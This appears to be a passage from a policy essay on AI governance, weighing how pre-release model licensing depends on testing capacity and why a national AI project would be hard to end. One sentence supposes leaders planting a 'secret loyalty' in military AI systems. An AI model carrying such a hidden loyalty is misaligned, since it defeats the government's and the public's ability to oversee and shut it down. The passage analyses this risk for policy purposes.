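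Licensing also depends on an agency able to carry it out. Commenting on a proposal to test models before release, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. An agency with too few testers might approve models it had barely examined. If it delayed approval instead, developers would have sole use of their strongest models for longer.

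A national project does badly on most of the questions. The legislature could write a five-year limit into the law that created it, but by then there might be no other developer able to take over the work. Legislators would probably renew the project rather than give up the country's lead in AI. If the project's leaders had planted a secret loyalty in systems that the army used, even a vote to end the project might not matter. To keep the option of ending it, the government would have to make sure from the start that at least one independent developer had enough chips and skilled staff to compete, which would bring back some of the rivalry that the merger was supposed to end.
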